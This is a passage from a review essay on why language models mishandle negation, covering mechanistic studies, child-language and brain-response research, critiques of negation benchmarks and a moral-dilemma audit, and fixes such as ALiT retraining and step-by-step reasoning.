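Many prompts with an equally strong pull had different outcomes, so pull explains only part of the failures. Among prompts where the word started with a probability of at least 0.8, the ban lowered it by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it failed. Some of this difference is inevitable, since a model that uses the word must still have given it a fairly high probability. But in many of the failures the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, though not by enough, as Yoon and colleagues would predict.

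Rana also found that in failures, the feed-forward layers near the end of the network pushed more strongly towards the banned word, while attention pushed against it less. The stronger push looks like competition, and the weaker resistance looks like inadequate correction. But late attention promotes the wrong answer in Zhou and colleagues' account, whereas in Rana's study it mostly opposes it. The problem may arise in different places in different models, or when answering a negated question rather than obeying a ban.

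Two other studies find that a small number of attention heads matter, but they don't establish what those heads do. Mann and colleagues told models not to mention a word, then disabled heads one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rise in the word's probability. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifying heads around layers 12 to 17, which resembles the competition that Zhou and colleagues describe. However, the study's baseline is doubtful, so it is unclear how much of the rise the instruction caused.

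In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, using 12,000 pairs of simple sentences. They found that its response to negation depended mostly on a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads reduced the model's measured sensitivity to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly increased it on an outside set of 360 pairs. Disabling random heads had almost no effect on either set. The heads are evidently involved in negation, but it is hard to describe them as the place where the model understands "not", because they help with one set of sentences and hurt with the other.

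The two accounts may partly describe the same process. A head that uses "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" helps with the ordinary question, but it acts as a shortcut head if "not" doesn't suppress it enough. Testing this would require disabling late attention and strengthening the correction in the same model on the same questions. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhou and colleagues used the base model and Yoon and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version.

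### Whether people do it differently

According to Yoon and colleagues, a person asked what is not the capital of Spain thinks of Madrid and uses that knowledge to exclude it. A model instead weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a default answer. The person's method would work for any country, but the model's fails if the suppression is too weak or if the default answer is that country's capital.

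The study included no experiment on how people answer these questions. The contrast rests on earlier psychological research, some of which asked people to judge whether sentences were true. Classical accounts hold that people first represent the positive statement and then revise it, but Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that later work suggests the steps need not happen strictly in that order. The eye-tracking evidence is similarly mixed.

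Zhou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite comparison. They cite neuroscience research as evidence that people construct a representation of the negated idea, and they found that this method is also the more important one in models. Both teams cite the same 2024 brain study by Zuanazzi and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the brain's representations of adjectives. There is so little agreement about how people process negation that it is premature to claim that models do it differently.

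At least one model can reject an answer after it has begun to favour it, so models don't always avoid the original answer by not retrieving it. In Rana's experiment, the probability of the banned word rose through the later layers even when the model obeyed the ban, peaking around layer 25 and falling only in the last few of the network's 28 layers. The model seems to retrieve the word and then reject it, much as people do on the classical account. However, a ban that names the word is different from a question that leaves the model to work it out.

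Ramnauth and Scassellati often detected the forbidden idea inside a model even when the prompt described it without naming it, so the model wasn't merely storing a word from the prompt. They suggest that the model may need to keep the idea available to check what it writes. This is only a possibility, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

Yoon and colleagues have better evidence for a narrower claim. Their benchmark suggests that being able to answer a question doesn't reliably help a model exclude that answer when the question is negated. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France is unlikely to name it when asked for a city that isn't the capital.

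### A limit of the design or a learned habit

These failures look more like a result of training than a fixed limit on what transformers can do with negation. Disabling some attention heads improved the results without further training, so the networks were already capable of doing better. OLMo 2's negative accuracy fell and then recovered while its design stayed the same. In Gemma 3 12B, strengthening changes that the model was already making corrected about two fifths of the failures tested.

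The habit could come from the objective, the text or both. Predicting the next word rewards a model for learning that "frog" often appears near "amphibian". On the training-text view, ordinary text does little to correct this association when "not" is nearby. If that view is right, we would expect the shortcut heads to form, so the two explanations may describe different stages of one process.

The studies can't separate the causes, because every language model they examined is a transformer trained to predict the next token from large amounts of text. For a fair test, researchers would have to train the same network on the same text with different objectives, then different networks with the same objective. They would also have to include stronger models. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the models'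 weights.

The fixed number of layers a transformer has for choosing each token remains a plausible cause of failure. If the model doesn't start to favour "Madrid" until late in the network, only a few layers are left to reject that answer and find another. In Rana's experiment, the obvious answer didn't emerge until layer 22 of 28. The successful cases show that the remaining layers can be enough, at least when the prompt names the word to avoid. But if running out of layers is a common reason for failure, models should do much better on the same questions when they can write down "Madrid" before deciding what to answer.

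## The case that the tests exaggerate the failure

Models may do badly on negation partly because the tests use it in ways that speakers rarely do. Almost nobody asks "What is not the capital of Spain?" and wants an answer. People also have trouble with negative sentences that serve no purpose, and young children can seem not to understand negation at all when the situation is odd enough.

If much of the failure comes from tests that use negation without a context that gives it a purpose, comparing models with toddlers is unfair. "It's not in the bucket" helps a toddler who is looking for a ball, but when a model is asked what is not the capital of Spain, nothing in the context explains why the question is being asked.

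### Denying what someone might believe

People mostly deny things that someone might otherwise believe. *The role of context in young children’s comprehension of negation* (Nordmeyer and Frank, 2014) describes how the psychologist Peter Wason tested this idea, called plausible denial, in 1965. He showed people eight coloured dots, seven of one colour and one of another. When people's descriptions of the dots highlighted the odd one as an exception, they were faster to judge negative sentences about it. If seven dots are red and one is blue, "The blue dot is not red" corrects a natural expectation, but there is much less reason to say "This red dot is not blue", even though it is just as true.

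De Villiers and Flusberg adapted this for children in 1975. In an example from Reuter and colleagues, a child sees seven bottles and one baby doll. The experimenter points to a toy and says "This is not a…" for the child to finish. When the experimenter pointed to the odd one out, two-year-olds made few mistakes and did no worse than three- and four-year-olds.

Children did much worse when the experimenter pointed to one of the common toys, so that the right answer was "baby doll". According to Nordmeyer and Frank, their typical mistake was to name the toy the experimenter was pointing to. A child who says that a bottle "is not a bottle" makes much the same mistake as a model that answers "Madrid". The same children could finish a negative sentence when there was a reason to say it, so the mistake doesn't show that they failed to understand "not".

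### Brain responses that ignore "not"

Adults' first reactions to a bare negative sentence can also look as if the "not" were absent. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain while people judged short sentences. They looked at the N400, a response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. Nordmeyer and Frank summarise the pattern:

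| Sentence | Truth | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird. | True | Smaller |
| A robin is not a bird. | False | Smaller |
| A robin is a truck. | False | Larger |
| A robin is not a truck. | True | Larger |

The response depended on whether the last word was related to "robin", not on whether the sentence was true. Language models that complete "Birds cannot" with "fly" show the same pattern.

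Nieuwland and Kuperberg tested the idea again in 2008 with sentences that someone might have a reason to say. Reuter and colleagues quote one of their sentences, "With the proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous", and a version about bulletproof vests. Many people think scuba diving is dangerous, so denying it is informative. Few people think bulletproof vests are dangerous, and that sentence produced a larger N400. When the negation was informative, false negative sentences also produced the same N400 as false positive ones, so the "not" was now affecting the brain's early response.

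One reason for caution is that natural sentences are often easier to predict, so the smaller N400 may partly show that people could guess the last word. Another is that the N400 measures a first reaction rather than a judgement. Someone whose brain responds strongly to "A robin is not a truck" can still go on to say it is true.

People may need more time to process negation. Kaup and colleagues found in 2006 that after reading "The door was open", people named a matching picture faster than a mismatching one when the picture appeared 750 milliseconds later. After "The door was not closed", they showed this advantage only when the delay was 1,000 milliseconds.

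Tests that score a model's next token record something like a first reaction, so it is misleading to compare their results with the answers people give after thinking.

### Children who seem not to understand "no apples"

Nordmeyer and Frank showed children two boys, one holding apples and one holding nothing, and said "Look at the boy who has no apples." An eye tracker recorded where 79 children aged two to four and 16 adults looked. Before each pair, the children saw three other boys, two with apples and one without, so that they would expect some boys to have apples.

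The table shows the share of time spent looking at the correct boy in the two seconds or so after the word "apples". The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Age | "The boy who has apples" | "The boy who has no apples" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 24% |
| 3 years | 72% | 46% |
| 4 years | 78% | 65% |
| Adults | 87% | 82% |

Two-year-olds looked mostly at the boy with apples whichever sentence they heard, and three-year-olds did no better than chance. Yet children start to say things like "no more juice" well before they are three, and most of the children tested were older than the toddlers who find a ball after being told where it is not.

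The researchers suspected that a boy with apples is more interesting than a boy with nothing. In a second experiment, with 77 other children, the boy without apples held something else, such as presents. The two-year-olds still failed. Three- and four-year-olds first looked towards the boy with apples and then switched to the other boy, after about 1.6 seconds at age three and 1.2 seconds at age four. They may have been finding the boy with apples to rule him out.

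The improvement was modest. In the second half of the two-second window, three-year-olds looked at the correct boy about 52% of the time and four-year-olds about 65%. The three-year-olds' gain became clear only after the researchers had seen the data and moved the window later. The new pictures also introduced another oddity, because a speaker would normally call the correct boy "the boy with the presents".

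Reuter and colleagues gave a better reason for using negation by telling stories in which one plate breaks and another nearly does. The 16 three-year-olds touched the correct plate more often than chance would predict, and did as well with negative sentences as with positive ones.

The 28 two-year-olds, aged 29 to 33 months, performed at chance on both kinds of sentence. Since they also failed with "broke", negation can't have been their only problem. Thirteen of them touched the same side of the screen on at least seven of the eight trials.

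The researchers then made the task easier by using different objects, such as an apple and a banana, shortening the wording and no longer mixing positive and negative sentences. Two-year-olds now succeeded as a group, but only because of the 14 who heard all the positive sentences first. The 14 who started with negative sentences were not reliably above chance on either kind of sentence.

Reuter and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds mainly need a context that makes the negation natural, while two-year-olds also have trouble working out what the sentence means. The evidence about three-year-olds comes partly from comparing separate studies, because every child in these experiments heard a supportive story. But a researcher who had only the result with the boys and apples would conclude that children start to understand "no" at around age four, long after they pass the search tasks.

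### Giving models a context

Early tests of language models lacked this support. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze gave BERT and similar models isolated statements with a word missing. They acknowledge as a key problem that the models could not decline to answer. Someone who hears only "Birds cannot…" might reasonably ask what the speaker has in mind, but a model had to supply a word.

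Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argued that nearly all research on negation in language models had treated it as a matter of truth and falsity and neglected how speakers use it. Their test put a sentence of context before the sentence the model had to complete. An invented example in this style is "Anna doesn't like dancing. At parties she never wants to…". The first sentence gives the model the information it needs, so the answer doesn't depend on facts about birds or capital cities.

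The models' sensitivity to negation varied, but the researchers called the overall picture "much more optimistic" than in earlier studies. This supports the view that the older tests underestimated the models. However, the new test both supplied a context and removed the need for factual knowledge, so either change could explain the better results.

A later paper, *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), was less encouraging. It also supplied all the necessary information in the text, but it added stricter controls. Some models that had seemed reasonably sensitive to negation, including the larger version of BERT, failed the control tests. A model can change its prediction after a negative context for reasons unrelated to the negation's meaning, such as reacting to the word "not" without working out what it applies to. The paper concludes that these models' understanding of negation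 has many limitations. The models tested are all small, older ones that fill in blanks, so the dispute reveals little about current chatbots.

### "What is never the capital of India?"

The same objection applies to the newest large benchmark. Yoon and colleagues made their negated questions by inserting a negation into ordinary ones, with results such as "What is never the capital of India?" and "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" Both are grammatical, but it is hard to imagine when someone would ask either.

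The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna check every question for three things:

| Check | Questions that failed |
|---|---|
| Is it grammatical? | 1.0% |
| Does the negation have one clear interpretation? | 5.1% |
| Does the negation apply to the whole of the original question? | 16.9% |

None of these checks tested whether anyone would actually ask the questions. The judge's instructions were to ignore naturalness and not to penalise unusual questions. The three researchers who checked a sample by hand used the same criteria. In 99% of cases, all three agreed on whether the meaning was clear, but in only 71% did they all agree on whether "never" negated the whole question.

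The question about India shows why "never" causes trouble. Kolkata was the capital of British India until 1911, so it is a wrong answer if "never" is read historically. The benchmark would still count it as correct because it is a city other than New Delhi.

Someone reading a test question may also suspect a typo or a trick. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is one letter away from "What is now the capital of Spain?" Chatbots receive many questions with typing errors, and developers train them to be helpful, which often means answering what the user probably meant. A model that answers "Madrid" may be sensibly correcting a likely typo.

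Treating "not" as a typing error can't be the full explanation. "By no means" is not a plausible typing error. The explanation also doesn't account for why models repeat their original answer more often when it is also their usual answer to negated questions. The experiments inside models suggest that in many failures the negation takes effect, but too weakly to change the answer.

The researchers judged the questions and the models' answers but report no results for people answering the questions, so the benchmark doesn't show how well people would do on it. Most adults would presumably avoid "Madrid", but it is less obvious how they would respond to "never" and "by no means" in a long series of questions, especially if they had to answer quickly.

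### Failing on negation or not knowing the fact

A test can also exaggerate the failure by counting a model's lack of knowledge as a failure to understand "not". Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, argue that earlier studies tested negation without accounting for what the model knew. When a model got a negated question wrong, the negation might have caused the error, or the model might have got the positive question wrong too.

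Kim and colleagues looked for cases where a model understands the positive question but misses the change in meaning when the question is negated. They call this "negation blindness" and designed four tasks to detect it, varying in complexity and in how tightly they constrain the answer. They report that negation blindness is real, so missing knowledge doesn't account for the failure. Yoon and colleagues reach the same conclusion by scoring negated questions only when the model has answered the original correctly.

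But checking the fact doesn't remove the oddness. In most matched pairs, only the negated question is odd, so a lower score on it could still come from either the "not" or the oddness.

### An audit with moral dilemmas

A study of moral advice shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he knows of a store that would be easy to rob. The models saw each dilemma with one of four proposals and had to answer "agree" or "disagree":

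| Proposal | Answer that counts as endorsing the robbery |
|---|---|
| They should rob the store. | Agree |
| They should not rob the store. | Disagree |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | Agree |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | Disagree |

Each model answered every version 30 times, producing about 27,000 usable answers. A consistent model should endorse the robbery equally often in all four versions. Elkins and Chun's Negation Sensitivity Index is the difference between the highest and lowest endorsement rates, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means a complete reversal.

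The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported these rates of endorsement across all the dilemmas:

| Models | "should" | "should not" | "should… even if" | "should not… if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 open-source models | 24% | 77% | 31% | 100% |
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 32% | 57% |
| 4 Chinese commercial models | 37% | 21% | 39% | 44% |

Elkins and Chun took the first row to mean that open-source models usually endorse an action when the proposal is not to do it, and always endorse it when the negation is compound. This sounds as if a model would recommend robbing a store when told that someone should not rob it.

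The raw answers suggest a less dramatic failure. Endorsing an action in the "should not" version means disagreeing with the proposal, so the open-source models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time, compared with 24% for "should". They rejected about three quarters of the proposals either way. That is a real failure, because adding "not" should have changed their answers. But the models seem to be answering "disagree" out of habit, or ignoring the "not", rather than preferring whatever the proposal forbids.

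The first version also misinterprets its own measure in places. In a scenario where a soldier must decide whether to fire on a building that may contain civilians, the open-source models endorsed firing 100% of the time for both "should" and "should not". By the paper's definition of endorsement, the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not, which is disturbing but consistent. The paper instead says they ignored the negation. A consistent model's endorsement rate would also stay the same under simple negation, yet the paper praises the Chinese models because their rate moved in the right direction. It changed by 16 points, compared with 9 for the US models.

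The measure also has a logical problem. "They should take the job" and "They should not take the job" are contraries, and both are false if either choice would be acceptable. In one of the dilemmas, a parent in poverty must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a badly paid one that fits the parent's pacifist values. Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable could sensibly disagree with both proposals, but the measure would count this person as opposing the weapons job in one version and endorsing it in the other.

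The answer format added to the confusion. Models had to answer "agree" or "disagree", but the prompt never specified that this meant agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. To reject robbery in the "should not" version, a model had to answer "agree", but a model that answered "disagree" might have meant that it disagreed with robbing the store. The format also put the decision before the explanation, so a model without a reasoning mode had to commit itself before writing any reasons.

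Elkins and Chun investigated this in a revised version, for which human coders read 198 of the responses in full. Of the 102 that the agree-or-disagree measure counted as endorsing the action, 39 (38%) did not endorse it. In some responses the decision conflicted with the explanation that followed it.

Some real instability remained. If the over-count were the same everywhere, the open-source models' rate of 77% would fall to roughly half, still well above their 24% for "should". This estimate is rough because the over-count may differ across models and proposals.

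Some models also coped with the same confusing prompt much better than others. In the paper's first version, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 on the index, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. The smallest open-source model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.89. In the revised paper, a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, compared with 0.47 for a version that doesn't. This is the only such comparison in the audit.

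Elkins and Chun argued that these swings were not just random variation, because the index rose when they set the models to always give their most probable answer. That argument is weak because this setting can magnify a small change in probability. If a model has a 55% chance of answering "agree" in one version and a 45% chance in another, the swing is 10 points when its answers vary at random, but 100 points when it always gives its most probable answer. The revised paper relies on the direction of this result, not its size.

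The researchers acknowledge that the proposals with "if" and "even if" are not natural English. They also had no human baseline. They argue that a question's wording typically shifts people's preferences by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is less than the swings they found in the open-source models. But that range comes from other studies with other questions. Nobody has given people these 14 dilemmas in all four versions with the same two answer buttons.

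### Failures that remain with ordinary wording

Many models also do badly when the negative sentence is ordinary, which suggests that odd questions aren't the only problem. "They should not rob the store" is an ordinary sentence, and in a story about a desperate father it denies something a reader may be considering. In the first version of the audit, the four open-source models never agreed with it, but they agreed with "They should rob the store" about half the time. All four are small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the confusing answer format may explain some of this.

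"A man isn't sleeping" is also an ordinary sentence. But when Vrabcová and colleagues asked whether a sentence like this followed from a description, and whether its positive version did, even the largest Qwen 2.5 model sometimes failed to give opposite answers when it answered without reasoning first.

The clearest evidence against the objection comes from tests that people have also taken. In *NegVQA*, the researchers did much better on a sample of their own negated questions about pictures than the best model did on the full set. People can evidently answer a question like "What is not parked in front of the garage?" even if they find it strange. But these researchers had built the test, so they knew better than most people what the questions were for.

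Comparing models with people can also make the models look better. On the test by So and colleagues, the two best models beat the average adult at picking the correct negation of a long sentence. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did about as well as the average adult, but without the human scores a reader might have assumed it was far behind.

The wording of the tests therefore seems to explain part of the failure, and probably more of it for strong models than for small ones. Small models fail even on simple, natural sentences, but much of the evidence of failure in the strongest models tested comes from questions that few people would ask or from answer formats that are easy to misread.

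### What a fair test would need

A user can easily give the negation a purpose by writing, "I'm making a quiz and need a wrong option for the capital of Spain. Which city is not the capital?" If a model answers "Seville" here but "Madrid" when asked the question without the context, the question alone was misleading. If it answers "Madrid" both times, the oddness of the question doesn't explain the error.

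The test should also have people answer the same items under the same conditions, and it should count only facts that the model demonstrably knows. Models should be able to reason before answering, since people can. Answers should be open-ended, so that a model can point out that a question is ambiguous or ask what the user means. If a model can only choose "agree" or "disagree", researchers can't tell whether it misunderstood the "not" or the answer options.

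Existing tests meet only some of these conditions:

| Test | Natural reason for the negation | People answered the same items | Checks that the model knows the fact | Reasoning allowed | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Not stated for the commercial models | Yes |
| Elkins and Chun | In the simple versions | No | Not needed | For some models | No |
| So and colleagues | No | 11 adults, 50 items | Not needed | No | No |
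| *NegVQA* | No | The researchers, 100 items | Compares overall scores only | No | No |

The missing human scores would be the easiest gap to fill. A few dozen volunteers could answer a sample of the questions from Yoon and colleagues in an afternoon.

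## What scale, reasoning and retraining show about the cause

The four explanations imply different fixes. If models lack suitable text, better text should help. If they need experience of the world and interaction with speakers, more text should help only a little. If the network has too few layers left to reject "Madrid" after retrieving it, a model should do better when it can write out its reasoning first. If the tests are at fault, clearer questions should be enough.

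| Explanation | Retraining the same network on text | Carry-over to new kinds of negation | Reasoning before answering | Clearer wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Large gain | Depends on how varied the new text is | Small gain | Small gain |
| No world or speakers | Gain only on the trained task | Little | Small gain | Small gain |
| Network and objective | Small gain if the design is the limit, large if the objective is | Good, if all negation relies on the same mechanism | Large gain | Small gain |
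| Tests | Large gain, because the model learns what the test wants | Good on similar tests | Some gain | Large gain |

These predictions are loose, and supporters of each view could dispute some of them.

### Early retraining methods

Hosseini and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT on negated sentences using a method called unlikelihood training. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the right word a high probability. Unlikelihood training penalises it for giving a wrong word a high probability, such as "fly" after "Birds cannot". If *p* is the probability of the wrong word, the penalty is

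−ln(1 − *p*)

This is 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 and only 0.11 when *p* is 0.1.

In a comparison by Rezaei and Blanco, the method raised BERT's accuracy on one set of negated inference questions from 52.7% to 74.5%. But accuracy rose only from 44.8% to 46.0% on a second set, and fell from 63.5% to 60.9% on a third.

In their own method, Rezaei and Blanco retrained models to judge whether the second sentence in each of their Wikipedia pairs was the real one or the reversed one. They then trained both the original and the retrained models to answer questions from CondaQA, a collection of passages containing negation. Crowdworkers had rewritten each passage three times, once to paraphrase the negated sentence, once to change the scope of the negation and once to remove the negation.

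| Model | Questions answered correctly, before and after retraining | Correct on all four versions of the passage, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 45.4% → 47.8% | 3.4% → 3.6% |
| BERT large | 48.5% → 51.9% | 3.6% → 11.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 48.2% → 57.3% | 2.4% → 17.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 64.9% → 68.0% | 29.6% → 34.0% |

This is the best evidence on whether retraining carries over to new kinds of negation. The Wikipedia sentences used only "not", "n't" and "never", while CondaQA has over 200 ways to negate, including "a lack of", "instead of" and "refuse". Both the retrained models and the versions they were compared with were also trained on CondaQA, so this training alone can't explain the difference.

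The largest gain is harder to interpret. RoBERTa base improved by 15.5 percentage points on the passages from which crowdworkers had removed the negation, twice its gain on the original passages, so its retraining may have helped it compare sentences in general. RoBERTa large gained more on the original passages, as it should if it had learned something about negation.

These results support the training-text explanation, because the same networks improved when trained on text with better contrasts. But the improvements were modest, and even the best model in the table answered all four versions correctly only about a third of the time.

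### A stronger correction for confident answers

Yoon and colleagues found that a negation often shifts a model's preference in the right direction but not far enough. They then developed the newest method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which trains the model to make a larger shift when it was more confident in its original answer.

ALiT works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The researchers record these scores for the ordinary question and for the negated one. They then extend the change between them to produce a target:

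target score = ordinary score + β × (negated score − ordinary score)

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing output on the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change. The researchers choose the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other token beats the original answer by at least as much as the original answer beat its closest rival on the ordinary question.

Here is an example with invented scores:

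| | Madrid | Paris | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 10 | 6 | Madrid, by 4 |
| Negated question, before training | 9 | 7 | Madrid, by 2 |
| Target, with β = 4 | 6 | 10 | Paris, by 4 |

The negation lowers Madrid's score by 1 point and raises Paris's by 1, so the model still answers "Madrid". Multiplying both changes by 4 puts Paris ahead by 4, the required margin. If these were the only two options, the probability of "Madrid" would be 88% before training, and the target would be 2%.

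A less confident model needs less correction. If Madrid had scored 7 and Paris 6 on the ordinary question, the same 1-point changes would already put Paris ahead by 1, which meets the margin, so β would stay at 1.

The researchers limit β to 20, so some targets fall short of the margin. They also penalise the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions, so that it doesn't just learn to avoid "Madrid".

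They applied ALiT to Gemma 3 12B, using 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, and compared it with three other methods:

- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability of the original answer.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to give a particular alternative, taken from another question of the same type.
- **Direct Preference Optimization** trains the model to prefer such an alternative to the original answer.

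With ALiT, the answer change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new PopQA questions and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. The table gives rounded figures, with PopQA first and the other five benchmarks second. Variety is 100% minus the most common answer's share of answers, averaged over question types.

| Method | Changed its answer | New answer in the right category | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
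| No retraining | 58% / 47% | 100% / 97% | 91% / 80% |
| ALiT | 97% / 85% | 100% / 98% | 87% / 76% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100% / 89% | 54% / 58% | 75% / 84% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% / 87% | 100% / 99% | 8% / 39% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 100% / 99% | 43% / 53% | 74% / 84% |

The three rival methods changed at least as many answers as ALiT, but each had a serious side effect. Unlikelihood training and Direct Preference Optimization taught the model to avoid "Madrid" but not to name another city, so about half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing. With supervised fine-tuning, the model nearly always named the right kind of thing, but on PopQA it gave the same answer to about 92% of the questions in a typical group.

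The model's usual answer to negated questions is a new shortcut, which fails whenever the model has to avoid that answer. When it was also the original answer, supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%.

ALiT raised the rate in these cases to 40.2%, and to 67.1% when the two answers differed. Both figures are well below ALiT's overall rates in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. ALiT therefore seems to help with the hardest cases but probably doesn't solve them.

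The model made these gains with little loss in its other abilities. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, and its average on four tests of general ability fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

### What successful retraining rules out

ALiT is strong evidence against a fixed architectural limit, at least for this kind of question. The method makes small adjustments to the network's existing weights, without adding layers or attention heads, and the model still answers in one go. If the network had too few layers to reject "Madrid", it would not have improved this much. The gain also fits the researchers' diagnosis that the correction is too weak, because ALiT mostly amplifies a change the model was already making.

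ALiT changes both the text and the objective, so its results don't show which was at fault. The model practises on thousands of matched questions, which supply contrasts that ordinary text lacks, and it trains towards a target that ordinary next-word prediction would never provide. Supervised fine-tuning used the same questions with a more ordinary objective, and the loss of variety suggests that the objective affects what a model learns from such contrasts. But the two methods also used different target answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

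The results are some evidence against the view that models need contact with the world and with speakers. PopQA has no pictures, but picture questions make up more than two thirds of the other five benchmarks. The answer change rate on those five is unlikely to have reached 85% unless the model had also improved on picture questions. Practice with text seems to have taught it to reject answers it would otherwise have taken from an image. But Gemma 3 had already learned from pictures, so this doesn't show that text alone would have been enough from the start.

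Those who think the tests exaggerate the failure interpret these results differently. A model trained on thousands of questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" may mainly learn that the person asking really does want a wrong answer. It would then score much better without understanding "not" any better. Yoon and colleagues didn't test ALiT on natural negative sentences, so they can't rule this out.

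They also don't show that ALiT carries over to new kinds of negation. The other five benchmarks cover new subjects, but they use the same four negation expressions and mostly the same kind of question. A model could do well on all of them and still misjudge the scope of a negation or confuse it with a contrary.

Successful retraining is also a poor guide to how children learn. Children don't get a target calculated from how strongly they would otherwise have said "Madrid". In the French experiment with invented words, 18-month-olds could apply "not" to a word researchers had just taught them, without needing thousands of matched examples. ALiT shows that a network can acquire a behaviour it lacked, but not that the network now has the concept a child has or that it acquired the behaviour in a similar way to a child.

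### Reasoning before answering

Unlike retraining, asking a model to reason doesn't change its weights. So if a model does much better on negation when it reasons, it must already have some knowledge of what "not" means and be failing to use it when it answers immediately.

Models from around 2023 often failed on negation even when they reasoned. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues had dozens of models work through logical problems step by step and found that changing a word such as "plausible" to "implausible" could cause errors.

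In 2025, Kim and colleagues made a direct comparison with four models, which are now old. The models answered questions about a passage in the study's four formats, from yes-or-no to free answers. The figures are the shares of all questions on which a model got the ordinary version right and then repeated its answer under negation, averaged over the formats:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
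|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% | 35% |

Reasoning helped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and format, although some of the gains were under one percentage point. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo on yes-or-no questions, where the failure rate rose from 31% to 35%.

One of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes shows why reasoning isn't always enough. Asked to name a Swedish actress who did *not* win an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*, the model wrote that Ingrid Bergman had won, noted that the question was about an actress who had not won, and then answered "Ingrid Bergman". It had written down both facts it needed but failed to combine them. In another case, its reasoning never mentioned the "not".

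Models trained to reason at greater length did better. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 general examples of worked reasoning and compared the result with the original model. They also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. The last column below is the number of repeated answers divided by the number of ordinary questions the model got right, so it is the opposite of the answer change rate. All figures are for free answers.

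| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Correct answers repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to reason | 86% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 48% |
| o1 | 91% | 38% |

Training the small Qwen model to reason helped far more than making it ten times larger. So although larger models generally do better on negation, size can't be the main obstacle here.

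In its reasoning about which player was not sent off in a football match, the Qwen model first identified Roy Keane, who had been sent off. It then wrote, "But wait, the question is asking which player was NOT sent off", and named somebody else. These steps look much like those in the classical account of how people process negation.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the extra training. To separate them, the researchers would have had to make the retrained model answer immediately as well. The comparison with o1 is even weaker evidence, because o1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differ in much more than whether they reason. In the audit by Elkins and Chun, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons was more consistent than the one that doesn't, which also suggests that reasoning helps.

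These results favour the explanation based on the network. Once a model has written "Roy Keane was sent off", it can use that sentence as input when it predicts the next word, so it no longer has to retrieve the name and reject it in a single pass. This fits the evidence from Zhou and colleagues that late attention can override a negation the model has already processed, because reasoning gives the model another chance to apply the negation.

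The simplest version of the training-text explanation, that models never learned what "not" does, becomes less plausible, because such a model would gain little from thinking longer. But training text could still cause the strong association that the model has to overcome. Kim and colleagues found that models repeated their answers more often when the answer was a well-known person or thing. They suggest, but didn't directly test, that models learn shortcuts for names that appear often in their training text and rely on those shortcuts less when they reason.

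Reasoning also improves results without giving the model a body, a scene or a speaker. That counts against the idea that models need such grounding to handle negation, though grounding might still improve the answers they give before reasoning.

The remaining failures are also hard to interpret. If the tests alone were to blame, a model that reasons before answering should usually work out what the question means, yet o1 still repeated 38% of its correct answers. In some of those cases, it may have treated an odd question as a mistake. But the questions came with a passage and the models could answer freely, so o1 could have said that the question was odd.

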